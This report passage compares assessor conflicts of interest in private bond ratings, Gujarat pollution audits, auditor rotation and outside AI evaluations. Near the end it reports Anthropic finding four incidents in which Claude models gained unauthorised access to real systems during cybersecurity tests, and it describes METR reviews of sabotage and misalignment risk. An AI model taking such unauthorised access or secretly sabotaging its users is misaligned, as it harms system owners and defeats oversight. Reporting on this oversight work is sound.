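Later researchers used insurers' regulatory filings, which cover far more bonds. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 284,676 bonds held by 772 US life insurers from the end of 2020 to the end of 2024. Among bonds from the same issuer in the same year, with controls for features such as collateral and maturity, privately rated bonds had capital charges 1.94 percentage points lower than other bonds, roughly the difference between BBB and BB-plus. Across all issuers, without those controls, privately rated bonds had charges 0.85 points higher, because riskier companies tend to use private ratings.

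For individual bonds that switched between public and private ratings, the charge was 1.76 points lower when the rating was private. This evidence comes from few bonds, since only about 0.1 percent of publicly rated bonds become privately rated in a given year. Owners may also choose to switch when it helps them. The comparison within issuers is less affected by that choice, though a company might still obtain private ratings for bonds that are safer in ways the filings do not record.

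Gschossmann and colleagues checked bond yields for such hidden safety. Among newly bought bonds with the same rating, privately rated ones yielded 0.95 percentage points more, which suggests that buyers thought them riskier. Among bonds from the same issuer, the yields did not differ significantly, as one would expect if the bonds were equally risky and only the ratings differed. But this estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with privately rated bonds yielding almost one percentage point less, which is about what buyers would accept if those bonds really were safer.

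Investors who may have to sell in a hurry also want a higher yield on bonds that are hard to sell. Credit ratings do not claim to measure this liquidity risk. Drexler and Polacek (2026) tried to separate it from default risk in *Market Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They found that life insurers earned 1.26 percentage points more on privately rated bonds than on publicly rated ones with the same grade and similar features. That is about the difference between A-minus and BBB-minus, which are three notches apart.

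To see how much of this was default risk, Drexler and Polacek treated bonds that later fell into the NAIC's lowest category as defaults. With the rating and other features held constant, the default rate was 0.5 percentage points higher for privately rated bonds than for publicly rated ones, or about one notch. The gap was 1.3 points, or about three notches, for the safer half of the bonds, and there was no gap for the riskier half. These estimates rest on 64 defaults among privately rated bonds and 172 among publicly rated ones, so a few more defaults could change them noticeably.

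They then used insurers' bond sales to measure liquidity. Selling a privately rated bond cost more than selling a publicly rated one, and the cost rose faster with the amount sold. For the sale of an entire issue, the difference was about 0.47 percentage points of yield. If one notch of default risk is worth 0.57 points, as it was between publicly rated BBB and BBB-minus bonds, default risk and liquidity together account for about 1.04 points of the 1.26-point difference in yield. The calculation is rough, but it shows that treating the whole difference as inflation would overstate how far the ratings are wrong. Secrecy may cause part of the liquidity cost, since a buyer who cannot see or trust the rating will offer less.

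Drexler and Polacek also found that once they controlled for a bond's yield, knowing that its rating was private no longer helped to predict default, which means the market had already priced in the extra risk. They conclude that the inflation is mainly a problem for regulation, because the capital rules accept a rating that buyers have learned to discount.

In *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School measured losses instead of defaults. They counted impairments, where an insurer writes down a bond in its accounts because it no longer expects to recover the full value. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to be impaired as publicly rated bonds with the same grade, and were downgraded less often. The researchers equated the difference to two to three notches. Among bonds that moved from a rating by the NAIC's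 own office to a private rating, upgrades were more than four times as common as downgrades, which fits the pattern in the withdrawn study.

KBRA published a reply by Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) within days of the first press reports. Some of their objections are reasonable despite KBRA's interest in the outcome. An impairment is an accounting decision, and the Columbia researchers counted a one-dollar write-down the same as one of several million. They inferred the gap in notches from impairment rates rather than observing it. Their data also do not identify which agency rated each bond, so careful and careless agencies are grouped together. Morningstar raised this last point too.

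Cox and colleagues also argue that the Columbia results are strongest for bonds below investment grade, which make up only about 10 percent of the private ratings, and that the researchers had no observable evidence for extending them to the rest. Drexler and Polacek published some such evidence three months later. They found the gap among the safer bonds but not among the riskier ones, which is puzzling given the Columbia results. The two teams measured different events over a few fairly calm years, and neither had many losses to work with. The evidence that private ratings are too high on average is stronger than the evidence about which part of the scale is inflated.

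The capital shortfall can look large or small depending on what it is compared with. The Columbia researchers estimated that accurate ratings would require life insurers to hold about $4.5 billion more capital. Cox and colleagues estimate about $4 billion, which they point out is only 0.5 percent of the industry's total capital. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate savings of $7.3 billion to $8.1 billion and compare them with the capital charges on bonds. They find that these charges are about 13 percent lower than they would be without inflated ratings. Both percentages can be right, because insurers hold far more capital than the minimum. A shortfall of this size does not endanger the industry as a whole, but some insurers rely on private ratings much more than others, and six had more than half of their bonds privately rated at the end of 2024.

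### Why insurers chose private ratings

Insurers say they use private ratings to keep sensitive information confidential. A 2021 reform of the capital rules made it possible to test this claim. Before the reform, an insurer had to hold 0.39 percent in capital against either a AAA or an A-minus bond. Afterwards the requirement was 0.16 percent for AAA and 1.02 percent for A-minus, so each notch in a rating made more difference to the capital required. The reform raised requirements much more for some insurers than for others, depending on the bonds they already owned. It gave the insurers it hit hardest a stronger reason to want high ratings, without giving them any new secrets to protect.

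These insurers bought more privately rated bonds. In Gschossmann and colleagues' data, an insurer whose exposure to the reform was one standard deviation higher increased the privately rated share of its portfolio by 0.77 percentage points, from an average of only 1.57 percent. The increase included privately rated bonds sold on public markets but not privately placed bonds with public ratings, so it is unlikely that insurers simply wanted more private debt. When the researchers corrected for inflated ratings, about half of the apparent fall in the riskiness of the insurers' portfolios disappeared.

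Drexler and Polacek found a similar response among large insurers, but in their data it peaked in 2021 and had vanished by 2025. They suggest that greater oversight may have made ratings harder to inflate. Since 2022 the NAIC has required insurers to submit a report explaining the reasoning behind each private rating, with penalties from 2024. It has more recently gained a power to overrule ratings, which NAIC minutes from the summer of 2026 describe as operational. However, Gschossmann and colleagues found that the response kept growing until their data ended in late 2024. The teams measured insurers' exposure at different dates, which may explain the conflict. Until this is resolved, there is only weak evidence that giving a regulator the confidential reasoning in these reports reduced inflation.

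### Assessments that only the client can read in full

Private ratings differ from public ones in more than secrecy. Most come from smaller agencies, and according to Drexler and Polacek, the investors who pay for them also benefit from a high grade. The NAIC's study found a gap of 1.9 notches for large agencies, which suggests that agency size does not fully explain the difference, but those securities were also ones that somebody had chosen to move. A cleaner test would compare public and private ratings by the same agency on similar bonds.

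Even so, the evidence suggests that a confidential assessment is riskiest for those who rely on its verdict without checking it themselves. Bond buyers could study the borrower and demand a higher yield, so a lenient rating did them little harm. The capital rules treated every rating of the same grade alike, so they made no adjustment for leniency. Many findings of AI audits also go unpublished, and a customer or regulator who accepts a developer's statement that its model passed an outside assessment has much the same problem. AI has no equivalent of a bond yield to show outsiders how much informed buyers trust the verdict.

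Confidentiality can also hurt a company that deserves a good verdict. If outsiders cannot check the reasoning, they may discount a careful assessment as heavily as a lenient one, as buyers seem to have done with some privately rated bonds. One way to protect trade secrets without asking everybody to trust the client is to show a regulator the full text. The regulator would need the reasoning as well as the result. From the end of 2019, insurers had to show the NAIC proof of their newer private ratings, yet the average gap the NAIC measured was wider in 2023 than in 2020. Its task force later voted to require that the explanatory reports ["possess analytical substance"], which suggests that some of them did not.

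## Trials and reforms that changed who picks, pays or informs the assessor

In each of those comparisons, someone involved chose what changed. S&P decided when to start charging issuers, Fitch decided where to grow, and insurers decided which bonds to move to private ratings. A randomized trial avoids this problem. The best one on assessors, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), took place among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's regulator to change who picked, paid and checked the auditors at about half of the plants in the trial.

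### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 a court order has required Gujarat's more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the ordinary system, the plant hired and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's water and air, and report the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Formal safeguards required auditors to renew their certification every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The Board could also decertify an auditor for false reports.

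Audit prices were suspiciously low. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At that price, an auditor would lose money by taking all the readings.

To check the auditors' readings, the researchers sent engineering college staff to repeat the measurements. The legal limit for particulate matter from boilers was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants put 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, and 7 percent above it. The re-checks put 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, probably because it was cheaper to write down a figure just under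 the limit than to measure a low one.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For the 2009 and 2010 audit years, 233 were under new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones.

| | Ordinary system | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
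| Who checks the work | The Board, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20 percent of readings unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings match the re-checks |

Under the old rules, auditors reported a pollutant within its limit 29 percentage points more often than the re-checks did, compared with about 5 points more often under the new rules. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors reported particulate levels just under the limit at 39 percent of plants, while the re-checks found such levels at 14 percent.

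Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year (9 of 42 in 2009 and 15 of 34 in 2010). When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, it reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. The trial therefore changed how the same firms reported, rather than only attracting honest auditors. A stricter within-firm comparison, which also subtracted the re-check readings, had a result in the same direction but was too imprecise to be conclusive.

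Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's about six months after the last audits. That estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the other group, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the plants had a history of violations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to detect.

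The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the Board penalized them most harshly. It seldom threatened to close a plant that was only slightly over a limit, but for readings more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of its actions were closure notices or orders to cut off the power. If the Board had ignored the reports, more accurate audits might have changed nothing at the plants.

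### Why the parts are hard to separate

Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with occasional re-checks. An auditor assigned at random for a fee below the cost of measurement would have a reason to skip the measurements.

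There is some evidence on the individual parts, but it does not come from the randomization. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, provided nothing else changed for those auditors at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a surprise re-check there.

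Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Firms that worked under both sets of rules had the extra income whichever plant they audited, yet they reported less honestly at the plants that had hired them.

The new rules cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues estimate the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effects could weaken over time, for instance if auditors began to collude with the people who re-check their work.

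### What India adopted

The Board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but they needed the court's permission and did not implement them until January 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the match, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial. Plants pay a fixed fee.

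The statewide scheme left out the trial's on-site re-checks. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by the organisation that helped fund the trial, reports that in 2019 officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. The officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. The 80 percent fall in false reports came from a package that included re-checks, so the statewide scheme may well achieve less.

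Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but kept their existing rules, which let plants certify themselves. Unlike Gujarat, neither state had third-party auditors to build on.

In August 2025 India's national government issued its own Environment Audit Rules, which assign projects to auditors at random. Auditors may not take a project with which they have financial, family or past consulting links, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out two weaknesses: nobody has to publish the audit reports, and an official's findings prevail if they conflict with an auditor's. Letting the official's findings prevail protects the public from a lenient auditor but not from a lenient official.

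### Assigning agencies to rate debt

The US Senate voted for a similar reform of credit ratings in May 2010. Under an amendment by Senator Al Franken, a new board made up mostly of investors would have assigned an agency to give each structured security its first rating. Issuers could still have bought further ratings from agencies of their choice.

Section 939F of the final Dodd-Frank Act only told the SEC to study an assignment system and then set one up if it found one necessary or appropriate. SEC staff delivered the study in December 2012 and recommended a round table, which took place in May 2013. The SEC did not adopt the system, so there is no record of how assigned agencies would have rated the same securities.

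The closest substitute comes from insurance regulation. In 2009 the NAIC stopped using credit ratings to set insurers' capital for residential mortgage securities and hired the investment manager PIMCO to estimate losses. It later hired BlackRock to do the same for commercial mortgages. Insurers no longer had any say in who assessed these securities. *Replacing Ratings* (Becker and Opp, 2013) found no sign that the two firms had exploited their own conflicts of interest as large investors. But in 2012 insurers needed only $3.7 billion of capital against structured securities, compared with the $19.4 billion the old system would have required. Changing the assessor did not make the regulation stricter, because the NAIC also changed the rule to require capital only for the losses PIMCO and BlackRock expected, with no buffer for anything worse.

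Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, raises a different objection to random assignment. If agencies get work by lottery at a fixed fee, they can raise their profits only by cutting costs, so they have little reason to improve their analysis. This is a good objection to a pure lottery, but the Senate's version would have let the board consider each agency's past performance, and the Gujarat trial paid auditors more for accuracy. However, a board might need years of defaults to tell which agencies rated well, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat could usually repeat a pollution reading within a couple of weeks.

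### What S&P did when there were no deals to win

Lucas, a former analyst at Moody's and the bank UBS, also offers historical evidence that ending issuer-pays would not make ratings accurate. Issuers sold $509 billion of subprime mortgage bonds in 2006, $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost none after that. S&P could then no longer win new subprime business by being lenient, and it had a reputation to repair. If fees were the whole problem, its ratings of existing bonds should have become realistic.

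In April 2008, UBS analysts predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds behind a set of market indices would lose at least some principal. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July, UBS named 257 bonds that it expected to lose everything. All 257 eventually did, but S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade that July. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to judge credit because issuers had paid them for decades without requiring that skill.

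Lucas worked at UBS when it made these forecasts, so the benchmark isn't neutral, although the forecasts proved accurate. S&P had other reasons to delay. A sharp downgrade amounts to admitting that the original rating was wrong, which is awkward for a company expecting lawsuits. Banks might also have punished S&P by withdrawing other business. Lucas finds this last reason implausible, because many investors insisted on S&P ratings and the banks' own analysts were already publishing bleak forecasts for subprime debt.

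The episode is good evidence that removing the incentive for a year or two does not repair bad ratings. It is weaker evidence about a permanent change, because Lucas blames the issuer-pays model for the original loss of skill. The episode also concerns S&P's monitoring of old ratings, and Griffin and Tang's comparison of two divisions within one agency suggests that the staff who dealt with the banks were more lenient than those who later monitored the deals.

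Lucas's argument helps explain why reform worked so quickly in Gujarat. The auditors there already knew how to measure pollution, and the same firms reported more honestly as soon as the rules changed. Rating a pool of mortgages is much harder, so an honest agency might still need years to learn to do it well.

### Paying for previews, and making investors pay

In June 2008 Moody's, S&P and Fitch agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge banks for preliminary reviews whether or not the banks hired them. Banks had been getting free previews of mortgage ratings and then hiring the agency with the best one. The new fee resembles the upfront payment in Bolton and colleagues' model.

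Lucas argues that making banks pay for previews did not help strict agencies, because no bank would pay for a preview from an agency it already expected to be strict. The arrangement that Bolton and colleagues found best required issuers to buy both ratings and publish them, whereas Cuomo's agreement let banks avoid an agency entirely.

Lucas would rather make agencies earn more from investors. His proposal would cap an agency's income from issuers at some percentage of what investors pay for its research, such as 100 percent. Agencies earn about 20 times as much from issuers as from research, so under a 100 percent cap, an agency that did not increase its research sales would have to give up 95 percent of its issuer income.

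Skreta and Veldkamp warn that an investor-pays market may collapse. Their warning applies less to this plan, because issuers would still pay for ratings. But since the cap ties income from ratings to income from research, weak demand for research would also shrink the supply of ratings. Lucas thinks the demand exists, and cites an estimate that US employers spend $5 billion a year on 74,000 in-house credit analysts. That spending shows demand for credit analysis, but investors may employ their own analysts to learn things their competitors don't know.

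Investors also have to want accurate ratings, and Lucas accepts that they often do not when regulators rely on ratings. He thinks agencies could improve now because the Dodd-Frank Act removed ratings from federal financial regulation and the NAIC stopped using them to set capital for mortgage securities.

### Opening the data to other agencies

SEC Rule 17g-5 left issuers free to choose and pay their rating agencies, but an amendment that took effect in 2010 made more information available to the agencies they didn't hire. The arranger of a structured security must post everything it gives the hired agency on a password-protected website, so that other agencies could publish their own ratings and expose inflated ones. To discourage agencies from viewing the information without rating deals, the rule requires any agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year to rate at least a tenth of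 them.

Lucas, citing the journalist Cezary Podkul, thinks the rule has "most likely" produced no unsolicited ratings. Rating a pool of mortgages and monitoring it for years is expensive, and nobody pays an uninvited agency to do it. An agency might also hesitate to embarrass a bank that hires it for other deals.

Access to data can still be useful despite this result. Before the crisis, agencies often lacked good loan data, and an assessor cannot find a problem in records it never sees. But access alone didn't give anyone a reason to do the work.

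### Second ratings and rotation in the European Union

A 2013 European Union regulation requires an issuer that wants a rating for a structured security to hire at least two independent agencies. The issuer still chooses both, so it can pick the two most generous. In Skreta and Veldkamp's setting, the rule would reduce the upward bias in published ratings but not remove it. Suppose an issuer consults three honest agencies whose errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ. If it publishes only the highest rating, that rating will exceed the truth by about 0.85σ on average. If it has to publish two, it will publish the two highest, and the expected excess of their average is about 0.42σ.

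That calculation assumes that agencies are honest. Griffin and colleagues' comparison of CDOs with one rating and CDOs with two suggests that a second rating may add little if agencies cater to issuers.

The same regulation introduced rotation, but only for re-securitizations, which are securities backed by other securitized debts, as many CDOs were. An agency may rate new re-securitizations from the same originator for at most four years and must then take a break. The European Commission had proposed a much wider rule. The narrow rule has produced almost no evidence about rotation, because few issuers sold these products after the crisis and the EU banned most new ones from 2019.

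### The NAIC's power to challenge a rating

The NAIC has tried to give insurers' regulators a way to reject individual ratings without replacing the whole system. In August 2024 it passed an amendment that lets its Securities Valuation Office challenge a rating the office does not consider a reasonable measure of risk. The power was due to start in January 2026, but the NAIC delayed it, according to KBRA's *Private Credit*. NAIC minutes from the summer of 2026 describe it as operational.

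The office can use the power only if its own assessment differs from the rating by at least three notches. A bond with a gap of 2.74 notches, the average in the NAIC's withdrawn comparison, could not be challenged. The threshold spares insurers disputes over honest differences of opinion, but an agency could still inflate ratings by one or two notches without much risk.

Even so, the prospect of a challenge may have changed what insurers bought. While the power was still a proposal, *NAIC proposal sees insurers snub debt rated by smaller agencies* reported that insurers were avoiding debt rated by smaller agencies. Bankers complained that some companies' ability to raise money was "materially impaired". They had an interest in saying so, and it is unclear whether the companies that lost access to funding were riskier than their ratings suggested. If insurers avoided small agencies regardless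 of the quality of their ratings, careful agencies would have suffered along with lenient ones.

The NAIC came under pressure from a senator and from life insurers in 2026. *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in September the NAIC defended its supervision of insurers' private credit to Senator Elizabeth Warren. That month, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) described new checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance. In October life insurers opposed an NAIC proposal. *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* (St. Clair, 2026) describes the dispute as being about capital rules for asset-backed securities, which are separate from the power to challenge ratings.

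### Who hires and inspects company auditors

Companies also pay the auditors of their financial accounts, and governments have spent decades trying to limit the resulting conflict of interest. In the best-known failure, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work, so it could have lost more than its audit fee by upsetting Enron. Enron collapsed the next year after admitting that it had overstated its profits.

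The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 took the choice of auditor at listed US companies away from the managers whose accounts are examined. The company still pays, but an audit committee of independent directors must hire the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. The Act also bans auditors from selling their audit clients several other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. These rules reduce managers' influence more than the company's, because directors may also prefer an auditor who causes no trouble and can still replace one who does.

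The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects a selection of each auditor's work. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) uses this difference in access to compare two groups of foreign auditors of US-listed companies, those subject to inspection and those not. Auditors subject to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. Countries that refused access may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the Gujarat evidence that auditors behave better when somebody may repeat their work.

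Inspection works less well if auditors know what the inspectors will look at. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and some used them to improve the files beforehand. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in internal training exams. In Gujarat, auditors knew that a fifth of their readings would be re-checked but did not know which ones.

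Rating agencies have an inspector too, the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings, which the Dodd-Frank Act created. In *Credit Rating Agencies*, Bradshaw (2021) reviewed the office's reports and judged that it neither deterred misconduct nor enforced the SEC's rules. The SEC has since imposed substantial penalties, including more than $49 million on six agencies in 2024 for failing to keep staff messages. But the law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of rating methods, so its inspectors cannot redo a rating and penalize an agency simply for getting it wrong.

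### Rotation of company auditors

In 2002, Congress also considered making companies change audit firms after a fixed number of years. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of the idea. The final Act only made the lead partner on an audit step aside after five years, and the firm can stay indefinitely. Under rules the European Union adopted in 2014, listed companies, banks and insurers must generally change firms after ten years, although member states can allow longer if the company invites competing bids or hires two auditors jointly.

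In theory, rotation helps because an auditor near the end of its term has few future fees to lose, and because a new auditor will soon see its work. But the new auditor has to learn the client's business and may miss things that an experienced one would notice.

*Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found evidence of that cost. Fraudulent accounts were more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a client, and the study found no sign that they became more likely after a long relationship. However, most of these companies had changed auditors by choice, and a company planning a fraud may want a new auditor.

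Italy is a better test because it has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) studied these forced changes in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* Outgoing auditors charged about 7 percent more than normal in their final year. New auditors charged about 16 percent less in their first year but more than normal later. The quality of reported earnings was also lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. Forced rotation therefore seems to do some harm, at least for a few years.

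Evidence on the other side comes from China, where audit partners have to rotate. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used records of the corrections that auditors made to clients' accounts before publication. Auditors made more corrections in a partner's last year before forced rotation and in the successor's first year. The outgoing partner may have been more careful because a colleague was about to read the files. Because only the partner changes, the firm keeps some of its knowledge of the client, but also its interest in the client's fees.

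Gujarat's ordinary system already required plants to change audit firms at least every three years, but auditors still understated pollution on a large scale. The rotation rule let each plant choose its next auditor, so auditors could still win business by being lenient. Duflo and colleagues suggest that, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, a regulator could assign auditors for several years at a time. This would keep some of the benefits of experience without letting the client choose.

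### What an auditor must do when a client withholds evidence

Financial auditing also has a rule for scope limitations, which are cases in which the client limits what the auditor can see. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, if managers impose a limit that could affect the opinion, the auditor must first ask them to remove it. If they refuse, the auditor must tell the directors responsible for oversight and look for another way to get the evidence.

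If the auditor cannot get the missing evidence another way, its response depends on how much that evidence could matter. Suppose a company won't let its auditor count the stock in one warehouse. If an error there could be significant but would affect only that part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which endorses the accounts except for the stock. If errors could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor must withdraw where the law allows it. Otherwise it must disclaim, which means stating publicly that it cannot give an opinion. An auditor should normally refuse a job if the client's conditions would make a disclaimer inevitable.

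A company therefore can't get a clean opinion by hiding the evidence, provided its auditor follows the standard. If its shares trade in the United States, it also can't easily do without one, because the SEC does not accept annual accounts with a disclaimer or an opinion qualified for limited scope. If the auditor resigns, the company must announce it within four business days. When Ernst & Young resigned from the server maker Super Micro Computer in October 2024, saying that it could no longer rely on what managers and the audit committee told it, the shares fell by about a third on the day of the announcement. A resignation is a warning, but it does not prove fraud. In Super Micro's case, a special committee later found no evidence of misconduct, and a new auditor approved the accounts.

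Rating agencies had no comparable rule before the crisis. An analyst who lacked good data on the loans in a mortgage security could still rate it AAA, and investors couldn't tell from the rating whether anyone had checked the loans. An audit report would at least have included a statement that the evidence was missing.

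## Case records of outside AI assessments

AI evaluators have no generally accepted rule on scope limitations, so when a developer withholds evidence, the consequences depend on the contract and on how frank the evaluator chooses to be. Since late 2025, developers and evaluators have published more about the terms they work under, including parts of contracts that used to be secret. These records describe who controls each step of an assessment, and in a few cases they also show how that control affected the published result.

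### Invitation and payment

In an external red-teaming campaign, OpenAI decides what to test, who will test it, which versions of the model they get and what form their reports take. This gives it almost complete control over selection and scope, but it has not always chosen lenient testers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had worked on its model o3 with the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

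OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). No payment depends on the result. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this kind of payment removes a rating agency's reason to lie for its fee. An evaluator might still soften a report to be invited back.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. The first evaluator the company named was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic pays for the work directly, although the same announcement says pooled or government funding would be better. Stanciuc's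 *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out criteria for choosing evaluators. They should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets the second criterion depends on whether one considers the whole firm or the business doing the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Enron's $52 million was also less than 1 percent of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, and it mattered a great deal to the people who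 handled the account. The Anthropic work may matter as much to Faculty, the Accenture business that leads it. That would give Anthropic an opportunity to influence the evaluations, but the arrangement is too new to show whether it has done so.

METR, which takes no payment from developers, is less exposed to this pressure. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. A developer in a dispute with METR could not bankrupt it, but could stop giving it access to unreleased models.

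### Narrow scope in hiring audits

An older example from hiring software shows how a client can influence an audit through scope alone. HireVue sells software that scores job applicants' recorded interviews. In January 2021 it announced that an audit by the consultancy ORCAA had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and objected that it covered only one narrow use. It had not examined the facial analysis or the predictions of job performance that critics had attacked. The auditor may have assessed that one use honestly, but HireVue announced the result as if the audit had covered more.

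New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor must compare how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, but need not look at age or disability. Employers still have some say over whether they need an audit, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and the employer initially decides whether its tool does so. The employer also chooses the auditor.

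In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the other 373 had broken the law, because an employer with no audit might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law did not apply to it.

### Model version, time and internal records

By default, OpenAI gives assessors the models it intends to release, and grants deeper access when it judges a test requires it. For GPT-5, biology and cybersecurity testers got versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's chain of thought. Where needed, OpenAI also agreed not to retain data from the tests, which partly addresses the worry that developers will train on evaluators' questions.

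Assessors often start on an early version of a model because the final one does not exist yet. METR had about three weeks to test early versions of o3 before its release in April 2025. It warned that it had worked quickly and that more effort would probably have got better performance from the model. A short test for dangerous abilities tends to err in the developer's favour, because testers are more likely to miss an ability than to imagine one.

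Assessors who have several weeks to work can still depend on the developer for all their facts. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, could become if someone retrained them for harm. Few outsiders had the equipment to do the retraining, so OpenAI did it and asked assessors to criticise the method. Over several weeks it sent them results and collected their recommendations. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers could see where it had overruled the assessors.

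METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would secretly act against the interests of the people using them. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and internal documents, received written answers from Anthropic and interviewed its staff. Both the report and the review changed during the process. The reviewers still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on good faith, and they did not think their review practices would hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

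Another review, in March 2026, assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It could also compare Anthropic's claims with its own measurements of the model, which partly protects against misleading answers.

Preparing records for an outsider can turn up problems that the developer has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one case. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff came across a set that the scan had overlooked. This set contained a fourth incident, from January.

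Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged and found no further cases as serious. Ghanem and Al-Bander would give this second search a low grade for independence, since one Claude model was checking the behaviour of others and might share their blind spots. The fourth incident came to light because METR was going to receive the files, so the prospect of an outside reader improved the evidence before METR drew any conclusion from it.

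### METR's review of October 2026

The most informative single case concerns Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026. One of its three main sections covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic claimed in that section that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR reviewed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October.

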